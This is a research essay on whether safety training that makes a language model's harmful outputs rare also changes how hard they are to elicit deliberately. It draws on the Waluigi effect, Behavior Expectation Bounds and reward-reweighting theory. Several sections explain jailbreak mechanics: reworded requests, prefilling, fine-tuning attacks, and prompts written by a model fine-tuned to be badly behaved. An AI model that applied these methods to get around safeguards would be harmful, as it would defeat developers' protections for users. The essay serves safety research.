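# Does making bad outputs rare make them easier to elicit on purpose?

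## Rare outputs, deliberate elicitation and two meanings of "easier"

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer ends. Normally the software picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more even or more concentrated on the likeliest tokens before the pick. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so the same input gives the same answer each time.

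The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Any particular long answer is therefore very improbable. Safety depends on the combined probability of a class of answers, such as all those that would really help someone make a poison.

Developers make such a model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) points out that this text contains enough bad behaviour for the model to learn it, and that base models take little effort to provoke. In safety training, which comes next, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, preferences between answers,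 or a numerical reward, to make harmful outputs unlikely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's ratings. Safety training usually targets a harmful mode, meaning a coherent pattern of bad output such as complying with dangerous requests or talking as a hostile persona.

A model trained for reward alone can drift into text that scores well and reads badly, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence. For a new distribution q and an old one p over answers y, it is

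KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log[q(y)/p(y)],

which is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, state the general solution to this kind of problem, though they need it for something else. If s(y) is the score and T the weight on the penalty, the best trade-off is q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(s(y)/T). Ideal training of this kind multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its score, and rescales.

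Suppose a base model gives harmful answers to a request 10% of the time. Reducing that to one in a million requires harmful answers to score 11.6·T below the others, and reducing it to zero requires an infinite gap. The KL divergence from the base model is about 0.105 (using natural logarithms) in both cases, so the penalty doesn't prevent the step from one in a million to zero. But the training pressure against harmful answers fades as they become rare, because an answer that almost never comes up during training is almost never marked down.

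Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) build on this picture in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They call training "support-preserving" if every output that was possible before it is still possible after it, and they argue that reweighting outputs in this way can suppress a behaviour but never delete it. This is correct but weaker than it sounds, because the last layer of a standard language model gives every token some positive probability. Even a model that had never read any chemistry would have a non-zero chance of writing out a synthesis. Positive probability therefore can't distinguish a behaviour that training has hidden from one that was never there, so we need to know how hard the behaviour is to elicit.

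### Rarity and elicitation cost

Rarity is how seldom a harmful output appears when people sample the model on ordinary inputs with ordinary settings. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. Rarity depends on the average of this probability over ordinary queries. Elicitation effort is what an adversary needs, in prompt length, attempts, hours, money or training steps, to get the output reliably. The adversary can search for the query most likely to produce it, and can sometimes also interfere with the sampling or the weights.

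Suppose a harmful output has probability one in a million on every query. The chance that it appears at least once in a million queries is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use the same figures in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* and get 1, which is the expected number of harmful outputs. A service that handles a billion queries a day would produce a thousand harmful outputs a day on average. Suppose also that one well-chosen input raises the probability to one half. Someone who knows that input needs two attempts on average to get the harmful output. If ordinary users never type it, the average probability over ordinary queries doesn't change.

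Two models can produce harmful outputs at the same average rate but differ greatly in how easy those outputs are to elicit on purpose. For example, one model might have a one-in-a-million probability of harm on every possible input, while another has a probability of one half on one ordinary query in 500,000 and zero on the rest. Each has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful output in a million independent queries. But an adversary who wants even odds of success needs about 693,000 attempts against the first model and only one against the second, using the right query. Counting harmful outputs in ordinary traffic would not reveal this difference without checking which queries produced them.

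Real models look more like the uneven one. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt at trickery, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. For one request to Phi-4, a safety-trained open model, the probability was just under one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording, a rise of about 200,000 times. For another request, it rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. These are single cases, and an automated judge scored the answers, but shifts of several orders of magnitude turned up across the set, so a low probability for one wording is weak evidence of a low probability for another.

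Rare outputs are not always easy to elicit. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a fingerprint designed to be irreversible. Anyone can calculate how improbable a given hash is, but finding an input that produces it is computationally infeasible. Whether a language model's rare outputs are also this hard to elicit is an empirical question.

An early experiment suggests that rarity is a poor guide to how easy an output is to elicit. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues took the base model Falcon-7b and chose target tokens spread evenly from the most to the least likely continuation of a text. For each target, they searched for a short string to put before the text that would make the target the model's top choice. They succeeded for 46% of the targets with strings of ten tokens or fewer. Among those targets, the length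 needed hardly depended on how unlikely the target was initially, and some of the least likely targets needed four tokens or fewer. A better search might have succeeded where this one failed, and results for a single token may not apply to a page of instructions. Later work such as *GenCtrl* (2026) gives a more general formal treatment of which outputs can be reached from a given start by some input.

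There is reason to expect safety training to do more to make bad outputs rare than to make them hard to elicit on purpose. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), training minimises an average loss, which leaves room for very bad outputs on a small set of rare inputs. The common remedy is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce bad outputs and train on those too. Wu and Hilton note that training against one search method generally gives only weak protection against others.

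Average-case measurements can predict the worst case to a degree. Jones and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities on at most 1,000 queries, fitted a curve to the ten highest, and extrapolated to the most dangerous query among as many as 90,000. Their predictions were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. But their test queries and later queries came from the same source, and their simulated adversaries did not adapt to failure. The result therefore still concerns how rare dangerous queries are in a fixed source, whereas a person who watches what fails and tries something else searches a different and larger space.

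### What the adversary controls

How hard it is to elicit a bad output from a model depends on the adversary's access to it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access that companies might give outside testers into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Attackers' access can be sorted in much the same way.

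An adversary with only chat access chooses the words of the prompt and the number of attempts. The International AI Safety Report (2025) estimates that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. These attackers usually face a whole service, not just a model. For example, Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists classifiers for biology and cybersecurity that run alongside the model and can decline a request. If bad outputs are hard to elicit through chat, that may be due as much to those filters as to any effect of safety training on the weights.

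Some interfaces also let the user control how the software samples and write the first words of the model's answer, which the model must then continue. Writing those first words is called prefilling, and it matters because a refusal normally comes there. Charnock and colleagues count control of the sampling algorithm and a view of token probabilities as grey-box access, along with fine-tuning (further training) on the user's own data. Companies can withdraw this access, as Anthropic has been doing. According to its *Claude Platform* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 dropped support for prefilling in February 2026, and by May Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 accepted only the default temperature. Such changes make elicitation harder for outsiders without changing the model's weights.

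Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the remaining kinds of access. That person can set the opening and the sampling, read and edit the model's internal activations, leave out any external filter, and use a fine-tuning attack, which trains the model further until the harmful behaviour comes back. The effort is then naturally measured in training examples, training steps and computer time. Calling a behaviour "easy" or "hard" to elicit means little without specifying the level of access.

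### Easier than before, or easier than it looks

The idea that safety training makes bad outputs easier to elicit can mean two things. The absolute claim is that eliciting them takes less effort after safety training than it did in the base model. The weaker, relative claim is that safety training increases their rarity far more than it increases the effort needed to elicit them.

Imagine a base model that complies with one dangerous request in ten, and a safety-trained version that complies with one in a million. Suppose an adversary needed two attempts before and needs twenty now. Harmful outputs have become 100,000 times rarer and ten times more expensive. The relative claim is true of this model, and the absolute claim is false. Someone who judged its safety by ordinary use would be badly misled, yet the training did make the adversary's job harder. (The comparison of factors is cleanest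 when cost means attempts. With prompt length or money it is looser.)

One difficulty for the absolute claim is that if base models need little provoking, there isn't much room to make elicitation easier. Wolf and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a long enough prompt can bring back any behaviour left with positive probability. They also report preliminary signs that RLHF makes undesired behaviour more sharply distinguishable from the rest of what the model does. This is a hint in favour of the absolute claim, because in their framework that distinguishability lets a prompt single out the behaviour. They leave the matter to later work.

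A base model, however, is awkward to question. Given a request for instructions, it may continue with three more questions, as if it were completing a forum page. Models are usually trained to refuse and to answer properly together, so a safety-trained model may produce a better harmful answer, once it gives one, than the base model ever did. If a good harmful answer then takes less effort to get, the cause could be the training in answering rather than the training in refusing. A fair test therefore also needs a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. Charnock and colleagues list such models among those a company could give to testers.

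What can training have done to a behaviour that has become rare? It may have removed it, in the sense that getting it back costs about as much as teaching it to a model that never had it. It may have suppressed it, lowering its probability while the means to produce it stay in the model, at a cost to the adversary that is the same as before. Or it may have suppressed it and lowered that cost. All of these can look identical in ordinary use. They differ in two comparisons:

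| Outcome | Cost compared with the base model | Cost compared with a model never taught the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Much higher | About the same |
| Suppression at unchanged cost | About the same | Much lower |
| Suppression at lower cost | Lower | Much lower |

Many results could fall between the table's rows. A tenfold increase in attempts, as in the example above, means the behaviour is harder to elicit, but it may be far from removed. Still, the table shows that a decisive experiment would have to compare the base model, the safety-trained model and a control that was never taught the behaviour, using the same attacks, level of access, budget and judge of success for all three. The control would cost the most, since someone has to pretrain a model on text that doesn't contain the behaviour.

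Very low rates of harmful output are hard to measure by ordinary sampling. If the rate is one in a million, 10,000 samples have a 99% chance of containing no harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which they make by adding a vector to its internal activations. For each harmful sample, they calculate the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the unsafe one. Adding up these ratios and dividing by the total number of samples gives an unbiased estimate of the real model's rate. The estimates matched brute-force counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model.

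### Disposition and knowledge

"Harmful behaviour" covers two things that training can change separately. One is a disposition, such as a tendency to comply with dangerous requests, to flatter or to insult. The other is the knowledge needed to carry out a harmful act. A model may know the relevant chemistry but refuse to share it, or try to help and get the chemistry wrong. Both may look like a failure to help. Charnock and colleagues make the related point that testers need to know whether a model failed on a dangerous question because it lacked the capability or because it was instructed not to answer.

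Experiments differ in whether they test a model's willingness, its knowledge, or both. Jones and colleagues check whether an answer contains the key ingredient of a dangerous recipe, so the model must be willing to answer and know the ingredient. Wolf and colleagues score sentences from very negative to very positive, so a model only has to produce a nasty tone. An attack that turns refusals into compliance shows that the willingness was recoverable, but not whether training could have erased the facts. Erasing the facts also doesn't make a model less willing.

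The distinction also matters for judging whether something has been removed from a model. Teaching a model a body of virology from scratch takes a great deal of text, while teaching rudeness to a model that has never been rude may take only a handful of examples. So if a short burst of fine-tuning brings rudeness back, the speed of its return is weak evidence that it was there all along, because a model that was never taught rudeness might have learned it just as fast. If detailed virology came back as quickly, and the fine-tuning examples contained none of it, that would be hard to explain unless the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

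## The view that suppressing a behaviour makes it easier to call up

The absolute claim is popularly called the Waluigi effect, after the crooked counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. The name comes from Cleo Nardo's essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published on the forum LessWrong in March 2023. Nardo defines the effect as follows: training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite. Wolf and colleagues, who cite the essay, built a mathematical framework in which this can happen. Together they make the best case for the absolute claim, and both start from the idea that a language model is a blend of characters whose shares change with the text it is continuing.

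### Why a good character might bring its opposite along

Nardo describes a language model as a simulator. Its training text came from many sources, factual and fictional, and it can continue a text in the manner of any of them. A prompt rarely shows which kind of source it came from, so the model mixes the predictions of all the sources and characters that fit. Each new sentence shifts the mixture roughly as Bayes' rule would, giving more weight to characters likely to produce that sentence and less to the others. So a developer who wants a polite assistant has to find text that an impolite character would be unlikely to produce, rather than just ask for politeness. This is difficult because many impolite characters can be polite when it suits them.

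Nardo then gives three reasons to expect the opposite character, treating them as three versions of one explanation. One is that rules tend to appear where people break them. A forum with a rule against discussing pink elephants has probably had people discussing them. Nardo imagines a prompt in which a chatbot agrees that croissants are terrible and that no patriot would eat one. A human reader might well suspect that the chatbot secretly likes croissants, and a model that has learned from human stories would give that possibility some weight too. This reasoning fits written instructions better than safety training, which usually changes the probability of answers without showing the model a rule. There are also many rules that hardly anyone breaks.

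Another reason comes from fiction, where villains often have the opposite traits to the heroes. Someone who knows the kind, dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians* can partly predict Cruella de Vil. But Cruella is a separate character, so a model that has learned this pattern should predict that a villain will appear in the story, not that the hero will become one.

The argument most relevant to how easily a behaviour can be elicited is about description length. Nardo thinks of a character as a list of traits, each with a number for how strongly the character has it, such as 0.8 for polite and −0.7 for racist. Defining the traits takes up nearly all of the description, because a concept like "polite" is far more complicated than a minus sign. Once training has picked out a particular good character, describing its opposite therefore takes only a few sign changes. Nardo first measures description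 length by Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces something), but suspects that the better measure is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the character. By that measure, a character with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a description length of ten bits.

This accounting omits that safety training also pushes against the opposite character, and the adversary needs extra bits to overcome that push. Suppose an elaborate villain takes 40 bits to specify in the base model, but only 5 once the corresponding hero is in place. If safety training also made the villain a million times less likely, overcoming that would take about 20 more bits. The total is 25, so the villain is still easier to elicit than it was in the base model. Plain rudeness, which the base model readily produces, takes perhaps 5 bits to specify from scratch. After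 the same training, it would take 1 bit to reverse the trained politeness and 20 to overcome the push against rudeness, about four times as many in total. On these made-up numbers, the argument works for intricate characters that a base model would hardly ever produce by itself, and fails for simple ones.

Complying with a dangerous request seems to be a simple trait. The articulate, knowledgeable assistant that complies is complex, and developers spend heavily to specify that character. An assistant of this kind that refuses nothing may be easier to elicit from a chatbot than from a base model, but that would be because the chatbot was trained to answer requests, not because it was trained to refuse some of them.

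The idea that reversing the sign of a change to a model produces the opposite behaviour has some experimental support. *Personality Vector* (2025) uses sets of weight changes that each strengthen a personality trait when added to a model. Subtracting the set for a high level of a trait lowered the model's score for it on a standard personality questionnaire, and subtracting the set for a low level raised the score. However, the altered models also began to insert disclaimers about being AIs without feelings, which the paper interprets as a sign that subtraction damages general conversation along with the trait. Subtraction therefore had side effects even for broad traits like extraversion, and it requires access to the model's weights.

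### Is the bad persona a trap?

Nardo also makes a bolder conjecture, that bad personas are attractors: a conversation eventually ends up in one and stays there. Nardo argues that good behaviour never rules out a bad character, which could be pretending, but a single bad line rules out a good character for the rest of the conversation, because a good character would never behave badly. As evidence, Nardo cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, also known as Sydney. Users posted conversations in which it turned rude or hostile, and Nardo saw none in which it became friendly again.

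Commenters on the essay pointed out that this argument mistakenly treats the risk of a lapse as the same at every step. Suppose the good persona always outputs A, the bad one outputs A half the time and B half the time, and each starts with a weight of 50%. Each A is twice as likely from the good persona, so it doubles the odds in that persona's favour, and after ten As the odds are 1,024 to 1. Good behaviour can't rule out the bad persona, but each A lowers the chance that the next output is B. The chance that a B ever appears is 50%, the bad persona's starting weight.

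However, a model can take in only a limited stretch of text, its context window. If the window holds ten outputs, the weight of the bad persona never falls below 1 in 1,025, and the chance of a B at each step never falls below about 1 in 2,050, so a B will come eventually. If the bad persona then produces only Bs, the model will never return to the good persona, and the conjecture is true of this modified model. But the waiting time for this collapse doubles with each additional output the window can hold, from about 2,000 outputs with a window of ten to about two quadrillion with a window of fifty. A word of real conversation provides far less evidence than an A does here, but real windows also hold many thousands of words. The essay's author accepted in the discussion that the collapse isn't inevitable, and pointed out that a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one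 word forever.

The other half of the asymmetry is also overstated. Fiction has many good characters who pretend to be bad, so one hostile line doesn't completely rule out the good persona. Developers can also train a model on conversations in which the assistant slips and then corrects itself, which would help it recover. One commenter got a harmful answer out of ChatGPT, and it refused the next request, though this was a casual trial. The Bing conversations were the ones that users found alarming enough to post, and they came from a single product whose safety training may have been poor.

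What does the argument imply for RLHF? Nardo argues that it can't remove a bad persona that pretends to be good, because such a persona gives the answers that raters reward. This seems right as far as it goes. Suppose a model is 60% sincere good persona, 30% openly bad and 10% bad but pretending. Training that eliminates only the openly bad part leaves about 86% sincere and 14% pretending. The pretender's share has risen a little, which is the grain of truth in the idea that training selects for it. But its odds against the sincere persona are still one to six, and the total weight of bad personas has dropped from 40% to 14%. This is an argument that suppression falls short of removal. To get to the absolute claim, one would need a reason why the pretender becomes easier to expose. (Nardo also points to the experiments of Perez and colleagues from 2022, in which some worrying stated preferences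 became more common with more RLHF.)

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) give one such reason in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, with a theorem they call "Waluigi emergence". They treat a model's output distribution as a combination of component distributions, which can loosely be thought of as personas. They combine these by raising each component's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying the results and rescaling. The weights sum to one. If the weight of a good persona increases but the overall distribution changes only a little, something must offset the effect of that increase. Under certain conditions, the offset must come from more weight on components that oppose the good persona.

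Safety training probably doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem applies only if the output changes less than the good persona's extra weight would change it by itself, but developers train for safety in order to change the output, at least on harmful requests. There is also a problem with the case the paper singles out, in which the bad persona is the only opposing component and no other component loses weight. Since the weights sum to one, the good persona's gain must then come out of the bad persona's share, so the bad persona shrinks and the overall change can't be small. The general inequality still holds, but it allows other well-behaved components to lose weight, and those losses, rather than growth in the bad persona, can offset the effect of the good persona's gain.

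Lee and colleagues caution that their components need not match anything identifiable inside a real model. Their theorem concerns weights, and they don't derive from it how long a prompt an adversary would need. They also conclude that, in their model, bringing out the bad persona and then suppressing it lowers the probability of bad outcomes more than reinforcing the good persona alone does, for the same small KL budget.

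### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf and colleagues do address the length of the prompt. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one kind of behaviour, such as agreeableness. A model's behaviour after a given prompt is the average score of the next sentence. They then write the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture:

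P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Training that makes the behaviour rare makes α small. The average score of P₋ must stay at or below a negative number γ for any preceding text.

The other important quantity is β, which measures how distinguishable the two components are. After P₋ has written some text, the probability of its next sentence under P₋ can be divided by the probability of that sentence under P₊. The components are β-distinguishable if the logarithm of this ratio is more than β on average, however long the text already is. This average is the KL divergence between the two components' predictions for the next sentence. With β = 4, a typical sentence from the bad component is about 55 times as probable under that component as under the good one, and with β = 20 it is nearly 500 million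 times as probable.

The proof is an exercise in updating odds. After a prompt s,

odds of the bad component = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies the odds in favour of that component by about e^β. Suppose α is 1 in 400 and β is 4. One such sentence moves the odds from about 400 to 1 against the bad component to about 7 to 1 against, and a second moves them to about 7 to 1 in favour. The logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) averages more than nβ over texts of n sentences, so at least one text of that length must reach nβ, and that text can serve as the prompt. Once the odds are high enough, the model behaves almost exactly like P₋.

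It remains to say how high is enough. Wolf and colleagues show that if P₊(s)/P₋(s) is below αε/4, the model's average score lies within ε of the bad component's. Setting e^(−nβ) equal to αε/4 and solving for n gives their theorem 1. There is a prompt that brings the average score below γ + ε, and the length that suffices, in sentences, is

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)/β.

The length of the sufficient prompt depends on the weight α only through its logarithm. Making the behaviour ten times rarer adds 2.3/β sentences to the prompt, or just over half a sentence if β is 4. This gives a sharp form of the relative claim, because the behaviour can become enormously rarer while the sufficient prompt grows by only a few sentences.

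The absolute claim holds only if β also changes. If ε = 0.1, the last two terms of the numerator add up to about 3.7. If safety training moves log 1/α from 6 to 18, the bad component becomes e^12, or about 160,000, times rarer.

| | Weight of bad component | β | Sentences that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 in 400 | 4 | 2.4 |
| After training, β unchanged | 1 in 66 million | 4 | 5.4 |
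| After training, β higher | 1 in 66 million | 20 | 1.1 |

If β stays at 4 after training, the adversary needs a prompt more than twice as long as before. If β rises to 20, a prompt less than half as long is enough, although the behaviour is 160,000 times rarer in ordinary use. The required length stays the same if β rises by a factor of (18 + 3.7)/(6 + 3.7), or about 2.2, which takes it from 4 to about 9. If β rises by more than that, the absolute claim is true of the bound.

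One way training could raise β is by making the good component produce bad outputs less often. Suppose the bad component produces a certain kind of insult half the time, and the good component, learned from ordinary human text, produces it 2% of the time. An insult in the text then favours the bad component by 25 to 1, or 3.2 in natural log units. If training cuts the good component's rate to one in a million, the same insult favours the bad component by 500,000 to 1, or 13.1. This is Nardo's asymmetry: the more consistent the good persona is, the more strongly a single lapse suggests that the text comes from a different one.

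There are preliminary signs that RLHF increases distinguishability, which means a higher β, but Wolf and colleagues leave it as an "open conjecture" that this makes bad outputs easier to elicit.

They also extend the theorem to some common defences, all of which lengthen the sufficient prompt without ruling one out:

- If the developer puts fixed instructions in front of every conversation, the sufficient length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a trial with Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained open model, a standard set of instructions delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence.
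- If the adversary works through a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies become part of the text and count as evidence for the good component. The adversary has to outweigh them, so the total length grows with the length of the replies.
- If the developer samples n answers and shows only the best, the numerator gains a term log n. Choosing from 100 answers costs the adversary 1.2 more sentences when β is 4.

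The result for conversations is hard to reconcile with the attractor conjecture. In this framework, a long, well-behaved conversation makes the bad component harder to reach, just as the run of As does.

### Are real models mixtures of this kind?

Wolf and colleagues point out that anyone can split a distribution over texts into a worse part and a better part, for example by sorting the sources of the training data. The mixture assumption is demanding only because of the properties the two parts must have. P₋ has to stay bad after *every* possible prompt, including long friendly ones, and it has to stay distinguishable from P₊ however long the text gets.

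As evidence, Wolf and colleagues took statements expressing the desired and undesired sides of 100 behaviours and examined the internal activations they produced in Llama models. A simple classifier could tell the two sides apart from these activations with about 95% accuracy on average. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that their output is a weighted sum of two stable speakers, since a model could use a representation of rudeness to avoid producing it.

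Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, test the idea of reweighting more directly. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or a manner from examples in its prompt, with no change to the weights. If the model is a mixture, then each example should multiply the odds of the matching component, and this predicts the shape of the curve that relates the number of examples to performance. They trained small models on text from five artificial generators and fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each curve. The Bayesian formula predicted the rest best, with an average error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the closest rival. When they fitted the whole curves, it did no better than the others. These small models had learned from a mixture by construction, which makes them a friendly test. But the formula also predicted the behaviour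 of real models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, on harmful behaviour as well as on ordinary tasks. (Their comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after safety training speaks against a rise in β, since the harmful behaviour started from a lower weight but was as learnable from examples as before.)

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reach the opposite conclusion. They test whether language models satisfy the martingale property. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data. In three experiments, they found that language models violate this property and that the models' uncertainty doesn't shrink as it should with more data. The two findings are compatible if models update in roughly the right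 direction without following Bayes' rule exactly. A mixture of components that are sensitive to order could also fail this test. The result is still evidence against treating α and β as precise quantities inside a model, and a comparison that depends on a factor of 2.2 needs them to be fairly precise.

The assumption about β deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Wolf and colleagues can relax it by letting the evidence per sentence shrink as the text grows, in proportion to 1/n^η for some η below 1. A sufficient prompt still exists, but it is longer. With η = 1/2, its length grows with the square of log 1/α instead of in proportion to log 1/α. But if the evidence shrinks so fast that its total has a ceiling, the construction fails, and the theorem no longer guarantees a sufficient prompt when α is small enough.

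Safety training could produce such a ceiling. The theorem treats the prompt as earlier text by the same speaker, so hostile sentences in it are evidence of a hostile speaker. But a chatbot's conversations have two speakers, and developers train it on many examples in which the user is hostile or asks for something dangerous and the assistant stays polite or refuses. These examples raise the probability that the good component assigns to good behaviour after hostile text, which makes a hostile prompt weaker evidence that the assistant will be hostile. This training lowers β in the formula, while removing bad behaviour from the assistant's own speech raises it. The framework does not determine which effect is larger.

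### From a prompt that exists to a prompt that someone can find

Proving that a prompt exists may not help an adversary find it, just as knowing that some input produces a given hash doesn't help anyone find that input. Wolf and colleagues' proof also gives a way to find the prompt, which is to have the bad component write it. They show that most prompts written this way work once they are long enough. For agreeableness, they estimated β at about 20 and the variance of the log-ratio at about 50 per sentence. With those estimates, if log 1/α is 18, five sentences from the bad component would succeed at least 90% of the time.

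Nobody has access to the bad component, so in their experiments Wolf and colleagues replaced it with a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned on statements showing the bad behaviour. Prompts written by this copy made Llama 2 13B chat show the behaviour after about three sentences, close to what their fitted values of α and β implied. The method is therefore practical for someone who can fine-tune a similar model, though a count of sentences leaves out the work of fine-tuning. They tested two behaviours this way, being disagreeable and opposing immigration, and judged each answer by its first sentence. So the trials tested the model's disposition rather than its knowledge, and didn't require it to keep up the behaviour for a page.

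*Mission Impossible* (2024) proves a theorem in which the adversary can shift the model's output only a limited amount by altering the query. This limit can be read as a computing budget. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that a successful prompt is within reach. The adversary's chances improve with a larger budget and with more harmful answers relative to safe ones, and they get worse if training has concentrated the model's output deep inside the safe region. The paper also argues that jailbreaks are hard to rule out, but in its theorem safety training that goes far enough makes the adversary's job harder, and nothing corresponds to a β that rises and undoes the gain.

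The last difficulty is that theorem 1 gives only an upper bound on the prompt length needed, so shorter prompts may work too. When training lowers the bound from 2.4 sentences to 1.1, the shortest prompt that works may have stayed at one sentence, or even grown from half a sentence to a whole one. The bound depends on β, which is an average over sentences that the bad component would typically write. An adversary who searches will look for the sentence that shifts the odds most, whether or not it is typical. Training could raise the average a great deal while leaving the most effective sentence no better, or even making it worse.

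The framework does settle the direction when training lowers α and leaves both components unchanged, because the odds of the bad component then fall after every prompt. The absolute claim therefore can't follow from rarity alone. For it to hold, training would also have to change P₋ or P₊ so that some prompt available to the adversary favours the bad component more strongly than any did before, by enough to offset the fall in α.

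## The view that training hides a behaviour and leaves it within reach

A weaker claim than the absolute one is that training suppresses a bad behaviour without removing it. Support for it comes partly from what training optimises and partly from what researchers have found inside trained models.

### What reward training aims at

Reward training with a KL penalty looks for the distribution p over answers that maximises

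average reward − λ · KL(p‖p₀),

where p₀ is the starting model and λ is the weight on the penalty. Write r(y) for the reward of answer y, and define

p\*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A few lines of algebra turn the first expression into λ·log Z − λ·KL(p‖p\*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence in the second vanishes only when p equals p\*. The optimum is therefore p\* itself, which is the reweighting formula that Wu and Hilton state.

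Z cancels when two answers are compared, so training multiplies the odds of the bad answer against the good one by exp(−gap/λ), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. With a gap of 10 and λ = 1, the factor is about 0.00005. A base model that gives harmful answers 10% of the time would then give them about once in 200,000 answers.

The factor is never exactly zero, but with λ = 0.1 the same gap makes it about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so nobody will ever see such an answer by sampling. Even a string that has nothing to do with the training has a positive probability.

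A better argument is based on the probability of the behaviour after an input that takes little effort to find. The formula multiplies the base model's odds in a given context, and those odds vary enormously between contexts. Suppose that once an answer has opened with a few agreeable words, the base model gives the harmful content 99.9% of the time, or at odds of 999 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the same factor leaves a probability of about 4.3%, so an adversary who can set the opening needs 23 attempts on average, while ordinary users see the behaviour once in 200,000 answers. This makes a suppressed behaviour different from a string that is merely possible. A thousand random tokens also have positive probability, but no easily found input raises it to 4% unless it spells the tokens out.

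The calculation assumes that the reward gap stays at 10 in the new context. If a disguised request fools the person or model that assigns the rewards, the gap may shrink to 2, and the harmful answer would then keep a probability of 99.3%. If developers anticipate the trick and penalise it heavily, the gap may grow. The optimum alone therefore doesn't determine how easy the behaviour is to elicit, because that also depends on how well the reward covers the inputs that adversaries try.

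### Why the pressure fades

Real training may also stop well short of the optimum. In reinforcement learning, software samples answers from the current model, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If the probability of a harmful answer is one in a million, 100,000 samples have about a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the training has nothing to penalise.

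Even with unlimited samples, progress would slow down. In a toy model, one adjustable number sets the log-odds of a bad answer against a good one. The slope of the average reward with respect to that number is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the bad answer. If training follows this slope, 1/p grows at a roughly constant rate once p is small. Lowering p from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore takes about a thousand times as much training as lowering it to one in a thousand did. Practical training does better than the toy model because it rescales its steps and because making one harmful answer less likely usually makes similar ones less likely too.

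The fading pressure matters most in contexts that the model rarely reaches. In the example above, an ideally trained model that found itself past the agreeable opening would turn back about 96% of the time. To learn this, it has to produce such openings during training and get rewarded for turning back. But the training is also making those openings rare, so the lesson may never come, and the model may go on with the harmful answer nearly as readily as the base model did. (*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) and *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) give related arguments that the learning signal concentrates on the first tokens of an answer.)

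This argument doesn't carry over unchanged to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on stored pairs of better and worse answers. The bad answer stays in the data however unlikely the model becomes to write it. The training signal from a pair weakens as the model comes to favour the better answer, but only slowly when λ is small. With λ = 0.1, a pair whose bad answer has become 22,000 times less likely relative to the good one still gives just over half its initial signal. DPO has a different gap in coverage, because the stored pairs don't include every kind of harmful answer.

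*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) draws a broader conclusion from research suggesting that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems makes models use existing abilities more reliably but doesn't give them new ones. It argues that safety training similarly makes models more likely to follow an existing habit of refusing, but leaves their ability to produce harmful content in place. The analogy is reasonable, but the premise is open to dispute. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only elicits them as a central debate. Training might also be able to remove an ability even if it can't create one.

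### Persistence as an assumption

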